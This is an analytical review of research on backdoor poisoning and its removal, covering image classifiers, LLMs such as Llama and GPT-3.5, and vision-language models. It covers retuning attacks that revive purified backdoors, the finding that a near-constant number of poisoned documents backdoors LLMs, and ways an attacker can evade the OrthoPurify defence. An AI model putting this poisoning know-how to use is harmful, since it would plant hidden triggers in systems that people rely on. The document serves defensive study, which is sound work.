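ANP looks much worse here than in the experiments of Min and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.4, which is closer to what a defender could do. They suggest the best threshold differs between attacks. At a 10% poisoning rate, ANP left an ASR of 4% for BadNets but 97% for SIG.

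They also fine-tuned after ANP, at the same rate. The ASR rose from 26% to 63% for the LF attack and from 16% to 35% for SSBA, although this step should have repaired clean accuracy without restoring the backdoor. Pruning had evidently left enough of these backdoors in place for training on clean images to strengthen them again. When they used FT-SAM after ANP instead, the ASR fell to 4% for both attacks.

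The score that Zhu and colleagues use to rank defences can mislead when comparing poisoning rates. Their Defence Effectiveness Rating is

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1]/2,

where ΔASR and ΔACC are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 50%. At a 1% poisoning rate, where the average ASR started at 75.6%, even a perfect defence could score only 87.8%. FT-SAM's average rating fell from 96.6% at 10% to 85.8% at 1%, mostly because there was less of a backdoor to remove.

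### Traffic signs and pretrained networks

On GTSRB, the effect of the poisoning rate looks different again. The table averages Min and colleagues' results for BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SSBA, the attacks they tested at all three rates.

| Defence | ASR at 5% | ASR at 1% | ASR at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 86.5% | 76.3% |
| FT+SAM | 12.4% | 34.9% | 26.1% |
| NGF | 14.6% | 23.4% | 15.7% |
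| ANP | 0.1% | 10.3% | 12.2% |
| I-BAU | 2.3% | 19.0% | 18.0% |

All four defences left a higher ASR at 1% poisoning than at 5%. Below 1%, the ASR fell again for three of them. BackdoorBench reports the same rise and fall for fine-tuning. Most of the remaining ASR came from Blended and SSBA. No defence left BadNets with an ASR above 0.7% at any poisoning rate, although on CIFAR-10 BadNets was the clearest example of a backdoor that gets harder to remove as the rate falls. Which backdoors survive at low rates thus depends on the dataset as well as the trigger.

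These defences mostly failed on the Swin Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Min and colleagues could not run ANP on this architecture. The table covers the BadNets, Blended and SSBA attacks on Tiny ImageNet.

| Defence | ASR at 5% | ASR at 1% | ASR at 0.5% | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 95.8% | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| I-BAU | 77.8% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 80.5% |
| FT+SAM | 57.8% | 70.7% | 47.0% | 81.3% |
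| NGF | 54.6% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 78.6% |

All three defences worked best at the lowest poisoning rate. Low rates therefore do not seem to make backdoors harder to remove from this network, which agrees with its FT-init results. On CIFAR-100, NGF reduced the average ASR to 9.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 70.0%. I-BAU and FT+SAM kept clean accuracy at about 83% but left average ASRs of 73% and 66%, respectively.

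FST and FT-init probably remove the backdoor better than these methods because they reset the classifier. On Tiny ImageNet, FST and FT+SAM both used a learning rate of 0.001, and FST made fewer passes through the clean images (15 compared with 20). FST's penalty was too weak to matter much there, yet it left an ASR of only 0.2%, compared with 58% for FT+SAM. Clean accuracy was 79.7% with FST and 81.3% with FT+SAM. For a backdoor planted by briefly training a pretrained network, replacing the last layer appears to work better than keeping it and searching for flatter minima or artificial triggers.

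## Whether the backdoor is removed or only suppressed

Linear probing trains only the classifier, so it cannot remove anything from the feature extractor. Min and colleagues found in 2023 that it worked at high poisoning rates. In those cases, the classifier had only stopped mapping the features of triggered images to the airplane class, so putting the old classifier back would restore the backdoor in full.

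A low ASR therefore doesn't show whether a network has lost the features that respond to the trigger or has only stopped using them. Full fine-tuning, pruning and FST also change the extractor, so a further experiment is needed to distinguish the two cases for these methods.

### Retraining with a few triggered images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how quickly a backdoor comes back. They took networks that a defence had already purified and trained them for five more passes on 1,000 images. All but a few of the images were clean. The rest carried the original trigger and the attacker's label: one image for the Blended attack, two for LC, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. They call this a retuning attack. A network that has lost its backdoor should respond to this attack like a network that never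 had one.

The experiments included two networks for comparison. One was a clean network, trained without poison. The other was a backdoored network after "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger, adds it to a tenth of the tuning images, keeps the correct labels and fine-tunes for 20 passes. A real defender couldn't do this, but it gives an idea of the best possible result. The defences included BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the network on images that carry it.

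The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at an original poisoning rate of 5%.

| Network | Average ASR before retuning | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | LC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
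| FT+SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

Across the networks and datasets in the study, retuning brought the ASR back to an average of about 82% after ANP and 85% after FST. FST had the lowest ASR of the five practical defences in this table before retuning, so a low ASR is a poor guide to how well a network will resist relearning the backdoor.

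Recovery was less uniform on larger networks. On ResNet-50, ASR recovered to only 18% for BadNets after purification with I-BAU and for LC after FT+SAM. But a clean ResNet-50 stayed below 5% in every test, so even these purified networks relearned the backdoor faster than a clean one.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, from a different group, reports the same contrast. Retuning raised the attack success rate above 80% in most cases after ANP, BTI-DBF and a third defence, whereas clean networks were resistant to retuning. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors in purified networks without changing the weights.

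The classifier's update rule suggests why so few images are enough. When the network trains on a triggered truck labelled "airplane", the effect on another triggered image depends on how similar the two images' features are. If the trigger adds an amount a to some feature of every triggered image, it contributes a² to that similarity. Suppose a is 8 in a purified network and 0.5 in a clean one. The contributions are then 64 and 0.25, so through this feature, a training step of the same size raises the "airplane" score of other triggered images 256 times as much in the purified network. Clean images in the retuning set do not counteract this effect if they lack the feature.

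These numbers are invented, and retuning also changes the extractor. But the calculation fits what happened to FST. In the t-SNE plots from 2023, triggered images still formed a separate group after FST, so the network could presumably learn to relabel the whole group from a few examples.

### Recovery at 10%, 5% and 1%

Min and colleagues ran the same test on networks with original poisoning rates of 10% and 1%. The table shows the ASR after retuning, averaged over BadNets, Blended and SSBA, the attacks they used at all three rates. The FT+SAM average covers only BadNets and SSBA.

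| Network | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, with no defence or retuning | 99.6% | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Exact purification | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| I-BAU | 99.1% | 98.0% | 84.5% |
| FST | 98.0% | 95.1% | 90.1% |
| BTI-DBF | 92.4% | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| FT+SAM | 90.8% | 86.1% | 48.6% |
| ANP | 89.6% | 79.2% | 45.4% |

Recovery was weaker at 1% poisoning after all five practical defences, but the size of the drop varied a lot. The drop was small after FST, and most of it reflects a weaker attack. SSBA had an ASR of only 80% at this rate before any defence, and retuning fully restored it. Average recovery fell by about half after ANP and FT+SAM. Retuning did not restore Blended at all after ANP. Its ASR was 0.8%, compared with 2.8% for a clean network.

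So a backdoor planted at a low poisoning rate may be harder to suppress but, after some defences, slower to return. This may be because the network learns a weaker response to the trigger from 500 triggered images than from 5,000. If the speed of relearning is proportional to the square of that response, halving the response would cut the speed to a quarter.

Case selection also affects this comparison, because the results at 1% cover only backdoors that the defences had managed to suppress. Min and colleagues left out LC at 1% because most defences could not suppress it, and they left out FT+SAM against Blended for the same reason. They did not test lower rates, where most defences have trouble removing the backdoor in the first place.

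Small differences in these results mean little. Min and colleagues retuned a clean network with Blended images for both the 5% and the 1% comparison. The original poisoning rate is irrelevant to a network that was never poisoned, yet the ASR was 8.1% in one case and 2.8% in the other.

### What fast relearning proves

The clean network rules out the simplest objection, that any network would learn these triggers from a handful of images. But this control depends on the number of triggered images. Min and colleagues report that using ten BadNets images instead of five would significantly raise the ASR of a clean network too. Retuning therefore shows that some networks learn the trigger faster than others, since clean networks can also learn it.

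A purified network also differs from a clean one in ways unrelated to the trigger. It has been pruned or trained further on a small dataset, which might make it easier to change in general. Researchers could test this with two more controls, by applying the defence to a clean network before retuning it and by retuning a purified network with a trigger it had never seen. If the purified network learned the new trigger as quickly as the old one, fast relearning would not be evidence that old features remain. Min and colleagues report neither control.

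Exact purification fills part of this gap, since those networks had once learned the backdoor and been tuned further, yet they resisted retuning. However, they had trained on many triggered images with correct labels. They may still detect the trigger but have learned to ignore it, so a low ASR after retuning would not prove that the features are gone either.

Recovery on clean data avoids the problem, because a network cannot learn what the trigger is from clean images. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of a backdoored network to perform badly on clean images and recorded which weights changed most, because these tended to be the weights that the backdoor depended on. They then set those weights to zero in the original network. This reduced the ASR to 0% for BadNets, Blended, LF and SSBA,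 with clean accuracy between 81% and 83%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images then raised accuracy to about 91%, but it also raised the ASR to 1.7% for BadNets, 6.4% for Blended, 5.6% for LF and 7.6% for SSBA.

If a network with 91% accuracy spread its errors evenly across the classes, its ASR would be about 1% even without a backdoor. The increase for BadNets may therefore mean only that the network had become better at recognising airplanes, while the increases for the other three attacks look like traces of the backdoor. When Lin and colleagues penalised large gradients during fine-tuning, the ASR stayed below 3% for all four attacks. Zhu and colleagues had seen a much larger recovery when they fine-tuned a pruned network with an LF backdoor.

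Further training doesn't always bring a backdoor back. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) studied malware classifiers. Their defence identifies neurons likely to serve the backdoor and reverses their updates on alternate training steps. On a dataset of Android apps, it left an ASR of 3.8%, 13.3%, 4.7% and 0.9% at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. After more training to regain clean accuracy, the ASR was 5.7%, 8.3%, 0.2% and 0.03%. This is encouraging, but a retuning attack with triggered apps would be a harder test.

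The poisoning rate mattered for FST on these apps too. FST left an ASR of 81% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 99% at 1%, but at most 2% at the two higher rates. Plain fine-tuning and linear probing failed at all four rates.

Another attack in the same study shows why a clean network is needed for comparison when judging whether a backdoor has been removed. The attacker builds the trigger from features that classifiers already associate with benign software, so it can fool even a classifier that never saw poisoned data, with an ASR of up to 90%. A high ASR therefore does not prove that a network has learned a backdoor. The defence of Nguyen and colleagues reduced the ASR to between 15% and 18%, far below the clean classifier's, so it must have done more than undo the poisoning. It also lowered clean accuracy from 99% to about 96.5%.

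Purified image classifiers most likely relearn the backdoor quickly because much of their old response to the trigger remains. Even if they are instead just easier to change, the practical risk is the same. Fine-tuning a purified network on new data may bring the backdoor back even when very little of that data is poisoned. In a network purified with FST, a single triggered image among 1,000 raised the ASR of the Blended attack from 1% to almost 100%.

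### The line between two networks

To explain why purified networks relearn so quickly, Min and colleagues used linear mode connectivity, which concerns the networks on a straight line between two trained ones. If W₀ stands for the weights of the backdoored network and W₁ for those of the purified one, the networks on the line are

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁, with t from 0 to 1.

At t = 0.5, every weight is the average of its two values. Two networks are linearly connected if the error stays low all along the line between them. A stretch where the error is clearly higher than at the ends is called a barrier. Peng and colleagues explain that networks with different starting weights often need their neurons reordered before the error stays low along the line. A purified network starts from the backdoored one, so their neurons usually still match.

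Min and colleagues measured the ASR at points along the line. After exact purification, it stayed low until t fell below 0.2, where more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. With the other defences, the ASR was already above 20% at values of t well above 0.2, in some cases not far below 0.5. They conclude that these defences stop too close to the backdoored network, so retuning can easily pull the weights back.

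A linear classifier with fixed features shows what the position on the line measures. Suppose a triggered truck's "airplane" score is 13 higher than its "truck" score in the backdoored network. Defence A lowers this difference to −3, and defence B lowers it to −52. At position t on the line, the difference is (1 − t) × 13 + t × (−3) for A and (1 − t) × 13 + t × (−52) for B.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
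|---|---|---|
| Lead after purification | −3 | −52 |
| Lead at t = 0.5 | 5 | −19.5 |
| Backdoor returns when t falls below | 0.81 | 0.20 |

Both defences have an ASR of zero on this image, but a small move back towards the old weights undoes A. In this example, the point where the backdoor returns depends on the purified network's margin against the target class on the triggered image, not on how far the weights have moved.

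Min and colleagues also conclude that backdoored and purified networks lie in separate basins, or low-loss regions, because the error on triggered images rises between them. The rise alone doesn't show this, because the error is near zero for the backdoored network and near 100% for the purified one, so it has to rise with or without a barrier. On clean images they found almost no barrier, which suggests that the two networks share a basin for the clean task.

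### Path-Aware Minimization

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the defence that Min and colleagues built on this analysis, trains the network so that the backdoor stays off even when the weights move part of the way back. Since the defender has no real triggered images, PAM uses BTI-DBF to make synthetic ones and gives them their correct labels. Starting from the backdoored weights W₀, each step works as follows:

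1. Take a batch of clean and synthetic triggered images.
2. Compute W_d = W₀ − W, the direction from the current weights W back to the backdoored ones.
3. Move temporarily in that direction by a fixed distance ρ, to W̃ = W + ρW_d/‖W_d‖.
4. Compute the gradient g of the classification loss at W̃.
5. Return to W and update it with that gradient, W ← W − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

For example, if W₀ is (3, 4), W is (0, 0) and ρ is 0.5, the temporary weights are (0.3, 0.4). (At the very first step W equals W₀, which leaves no direction to move in, so an implementation has to treat that step separately.)

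The backdoor is stronger at W̃ than at W, so the network makes larger errors on the synthetic triggered images at W̃. These errors continue to produce gradients for training after the errors at W have almost disappeared. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at temporarily shifted weights, but it shifts them in the direction that raises the loss most, while PAM always shifts them towards the backdoored network.

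When Min and colleagues combined the simplified FT+SAM with the same kind of synthetic images, retuning brought the ASR back to between 92% and 100% for all four attacks at a 5% poisoning rate, compared with between 3% and 8% after PAM. Synthetic triggers and a general search for flatter minima were not enough to keep the backdoor from returning, which is good evidence that the direction of the temporary move is important.

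The next table averages the results over the attacks in each setting.

| Setting | PAM: ASR before retuning | PAM: ASR after retuning | Exact purification: ASR after retuning | Clean accuracy before and after PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 10% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 92.0%, 92.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 5% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 94.6%, 92.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 1% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 94.9%, 92.6% |
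| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, 5% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 94.1%, 92.4% |
| DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10, 5% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 89.6%, 87.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, 5% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 78.8%, 75.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet, 5% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 73.1%, 68.2% |

PAM came close to exact purification in most settings, and its results did not get worse at a 1% poisoning rate. It did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where retuning raised the ASR of SSBA to 14% and clean accuracy fell by almost five points. (Min and colleagues write that the average ASR after retuning is below 4.5% on all three datasets, which their own Tiny ImageNet results contradict.)

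A larger distance ρ makes the backdoor harder to restore by retuning but lowers clean accuracy. For Blended at a 5% poisoning rate, the ASR after retuning was 33% with ρ = 0.1, 10% with ρ = 0.3 and 0.3% with ρ = 0.9, while clean accuracy before retuning fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used ρ = 0.5 for Blended and SSBA but 0.9 for BadNets and LC. They recommend choosing ρ to keep clean accuracy above a fixed limit, such as 92%, because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

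PAM also depends on how well the synthetic triggers match the real one. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning* argues that BTI-DBF reconstructs some triggers poorly, especially when the backdoor is not clearly separate from the clean task. It describes PAM's results as promising overall but limited against such backdoors.

The same work sets a stricter standard for removal, under which unlearning is complete only if the backdoor has no remaining effect and the network performs about as well on clean data as one that was never poisoned. It argues that to come close to this standard, the tuning images must affect the network much as real triggered images do, while interfering as little as possible with the clean task. Ordinary clean images often do not meet the first requirement. The proposed defence searches for altered images that meet both, and the reported ASR then stays low even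 when an attacker tries to reactivate the backdoor.

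## Evidence from language and vision-language models

Min and colleagues found the pattern in image classifiers by planting the same backdoor at several poisoning rates and then fine-tuning each network on the same clean data. None of the language-model studies discussed here repeats that test. Some vary the amount of poison but mostly measure whether the backdoor forms, and others apply clean fine-tuning without comparing poisoning rates.

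### How the setting differs

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the attacker chooses a target behaviour, such as switching to German, rather than a fixed target class. The ASR is the share of triggered prompts that produce this behaviour.

These models also have no small classifier to reset, so FE-tuning and FST don't carry over directly. The last layer scores every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and a defender who replaced it with random weights would have to retrain the model to generate text.

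The attacker usually starts from a pretrained model and adds the backdoor with brief fine-tuning. When Min and colleagues did this with a Swin Transformer, low poisoning rates did not make the backdoor harder to remove.

### Poison count and poisoning rate

Experiments on CIFAR-10 can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters, because the dataset has a fixed size. Training sets for language models vary widely in size, which makes the two easier to separate.

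In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained the start of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

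With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poisoning rate fell by a factor of about 22 with little effect on the attack.

The same held for fine-tuning. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Souly and colleagues fitted the curve

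ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β shows that an attacker facing 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only about five more poisoned ones, whatever ASR they want. (Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.)

More clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found, in language models and an image classifier, that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor on its own but planted one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every training example has both the trigger and the bad answer, the model can fit them by always giving the bad answer. To fit clean examples as well, it has to learn to give the bad answer only when the trigger is present.

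These results concern planting a backdoor. They do not show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples determines how well the backdoor survives later clean training.

### Clean training after the poison

Souly and colleagues also ran the language-model experiment that comes closest to testing this. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied how often a poisoned batch occurred and what share of its examples carried the trigger. Once the ASR was close to 100%, they continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps.

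The attack success rate fell slowly, and at different speeds for different mixtures. But Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures, and one backdoor that at first weakened faster than another was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. They decline to draw any conclusion about which mixtures make a backdoor last.

They also varied the number of poisoned examples in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. They put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, mixed with an equal number of harmful requests that the model should refuse, so half of the examples in this phase always carried the trigger. After 100,000 further examples of ordinary instructions, the number of poisoned examples no longer mattered and the ASR was near zero in every case, but this is a hundred times as many examples as the defender had in the main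 CIFAR-10 experiments.

A third test planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo at poisoning rates of 0.9% and 1.8%. Further training on about 100 German questions with English answers brought the ASR below 30%, though not to zero. The two rates are too close together to reveal a trend. The further training also directly taught the model not to answer in German, which ordinary clean data would not do.

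Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on the behaviour it produces and the design of its trigger. Souly and colleagues cite pretraining experiments at a poisoning rate of 0.1% in which gibberish backdoors survived later training, but backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning reduced the ASR of simple text triggers to 0% in one small model and below 5% in another, while triggers optimised to persist remained effective. These figures compare triggers and models, not poisoning rates.

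### Bias backdoors at low and high ratios

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) tested defences at poisoning ratios of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%, which lie on both sides of the threshold for dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker builds the model and can poison as much of the fine-tuning data as they like. They aim to make Llama-2-7b-chat write more negatively or more positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI.

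Neither defence is plain clean fine-tuning. CROW is closer, since it fine-tunes the model so that its hidden activations change consistently from layer to layer. CleanGen leaves the weights unchanged and instead compares the model's token probabilities with those of a clean model as the model generates text, replacing suspicious tokens.

Another language model rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the model without a backdoor scored 0.13. The table shows the average score over the three topics for the standard version of each negative backdoor. CBA and EmbedX use particular words as triggers, while in the other three attacks the topic itself is the trigger. VPI trains the model on negative answers written by GPT-4, the SFT attack trains it on negative answers from Llama itself, and DPO trains it to prefer a negative answer to its usual one.

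| Attack | Score before defence at 5%, 33%, 50%, 100% | Score after CROW at 5%, 33%, 50%, 100% |
|---|---|---|
| VPI | 0.40, 0.36, 0.36, 0.39 | 0.33, 0.39, 0.41, 0.46 |
| EmbedX | 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.19, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 |
| CBA | 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.15, 0.15, 0.14 |
| SFT | 0.13, 0.15, 0.14, 0.42 | 0.11, 0.14, 0.13, 0.11 |
| DPO | 0.33, 0.28, 0.23, 0.34 | 0.17, 0.15, 0.14, 0.19 |

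VPI gives the most useful comparison because it worked well at every ratio, with little difference between ratios before the defence. After CROW, the score rose with each increase in the ratio, including from 0.33 at 5% to 0.41 at 50%. CROW reduced the bias somewhat at 5%, but at 100% the answers were more negative after the defence than before it. This trend is the reverse of the one in image classifiers, and it holds even without the 100% result.

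The other attacks show no such rise. CROW removed nearly all of the bias from the SFT attack at 100%, but that attack hardly worked at the lower ratios, so there was little bias to remove. CleanGen brought the scores close to 0.13 at nearly every ratio. Das and colleagues conclude that a higher ratio, if it has any effect, makes these backdoors slightly more resistant.

### Clean fine-tuning of vision-language models

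A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two such models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They fine-tuned only the adapter, the part that converts image features into input for the language model. The training set had 3,000 examples, and the default poisoning rate was 10%. They raised the rate to between 15% and 30% for attacks that were too weak at 10%.

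Triggered images made the models write a fixed phrase. In four attacks the phrase replaced the whole answer, while TrojVLM and VLOOD inserted it into an otherwise normal answer. The defender then fine-tuned the adapter for two passes over 1,000 clean examples. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning for image captions and for questions about images. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was at least 92% in every case except VLOOD on LLaVA captions, where it was 82%.

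| Attack | LLaVA captions | LLaVA questions | Qwen captions | Qwen questions | Qwen questions: task score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.44% | 99.22% | 58.98% | 7.23% | 84.2, 58.0 |
| Blended | 93.16% | 98.05% | 19.34% | 0.20% | 83.6, 8.7 |
| WaNet | 96.29% | 87.50% | 4.88% | 0% | 84.9, 36.7 |
| SSBA | 83.59% | 94.34% | 36.91% | 0% | 83.1, 65.0 |
| TrojVLM | 96.09% | 99.02% | 96.09% | 0% | 83.7, 37.3 |
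| VLOOD | 28.32% | 95.51% | 91.02% | 93.95% | 85.3, 85.7 |

On LLaVA captions, clean fine-tuning left an ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks. On Qwen questions, it reduced Blended's ASR to 0.20%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 84 to 9. Only the VLOOD model maintained its score on Qwen questions, and its backdoor survived. Fine-tuning clearly succeeded only against WaNet on Qwen captions, where it left an ASR below 5% without reducing caption quality.

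All of these attacks used a poisoning rate of at least 10%, the range in which Min and colleagues removed every backdoor they tested on CIFAR-10. The Blended attack on LLaVA questions still survived at a rate of 30%, so a high poisoning rate is evidently not enough for fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples might explain part of this. Ten percent of 3,000 is 300 examples, which would be only 0.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set. If the number matters more than the poisoning rate, these models were lightly poisoned, and we would expect fine-tuning to fail to remove the backdoor. But LLaVA and Qwen often gave very different results with the same number of poisoned examples, and Yang and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set, so the number and the rate always changed together.

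Fine-tuning raised LLaVA's caption score (CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people) by 7 to 21 points for all six attacks, but most of the backdoors stayed. The adapter learned a good deal from the clean images, so a lack of remaining error on clean data does not seem to be why they stayed.

### Hijacked directions in the weights

Yang and colleagues look for the cause in the weights. For a layer of the adapter, let ΔW = W − W_pre be its backdoored weights minus its pretrained weights. For an input z, the attacker's fine-tuning adds ΔW·z to the layer's output. They computed the input directions to which ΔW responds most strongly, then did the same for an adapter fine-tuned only on clean data. In LLaVA, most of the leading directions were within 30 degrees of the clean ones, but one was consistently more than 70 degrees away. They call this "direction hijacking" because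 the backdoor takes over a few directions the model would otherwise have used for its task.

Their defence, OrthoPurify, removes these directions. If the columns of D are the hijacked directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new weights are

W_pur = W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ.

Suppose z is (3, 4) and the only hijacked direction is (0, 1). Once that direction is removed from ΔW's input, ΔW acts on (3, 0) instead of (3, 4), while the pretrained weights still receive the whole input. The defender has no clean adapter to compare with, but can get a close enough substitute by training for eight steps from the pretrained weights on 64 clean examples.

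OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to 0% for all six attacks, on both models and both tasks. The choice of directions mattered. For BadNets on LLaVA captions, removing the three hijacked directions among the top ten brought the ASR to 0%, but removing three at random left it at 71% on average, and removing the three most similar to clean fine-tuning left it at 84%.

Clean fine-tuning probably barely changes the weights along the hijacked directions because clean inputs have almost no component along them, just as clean images cannot change the weight on a feature they never activate. Yang and colleagues report that at least 93% of the squared size of ΔW along these directions remained after clean fine-tuning and the three other existing defences they tested, but they do not measure the components of clean inputs.

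A backdoor can stop firing even when most of these weight changes remain, as they did after Fine-Pruning, which reduced the ASR of BadNets on LLaVA captions to 0.59%. When Yang and colleagues retrained the purified models on poisoned data, 50 examples were enough to restore a high ASR after Fine-Pruning, but the backdoor returned much more slowly after OrthoPurify.

This account concerns changes in the weights, whereas entanglement concerns the features of triggered inputs. Part of the backdoor lies in directions that clean fine-tuning barely uses, and clean fine-tuning still fails to remove the backdoor. This supports the earlier argument that separation alone does not make a backdoor easy to remove. However, the separation is only partial. When Yang and colleagues kept only the hijacked directions of ΔW, the ASR was low, so the backdoor also depends on directions it shares with the normal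 task.

Forcing the backdoor to overlap more with the clean directions partly protected it. An attacker who penalised changes outside those directions kept an attack success rate of 95% after OrthoPurify at its default setting, which removes directions more than 50 degrees from the clean ones. Lowering this threshold to 20 degrees removed the backdoor. When the penalty was too strong, the attack failed even without a defence.

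If lower poisoning rates increase overlap, the hijacked directions should move closer to the clean ones as the rate falls. Yang and colleagues tested BadNets on LLaVA captioning at poisoning rates from 10% to 100%, and the attack success rate after OrthoPurify was 0% at every rate. They did not run clean fine-tuning across these rates, and they tested no poisoned model below 10%, where fine-tuning starts to fail on image classifiers.
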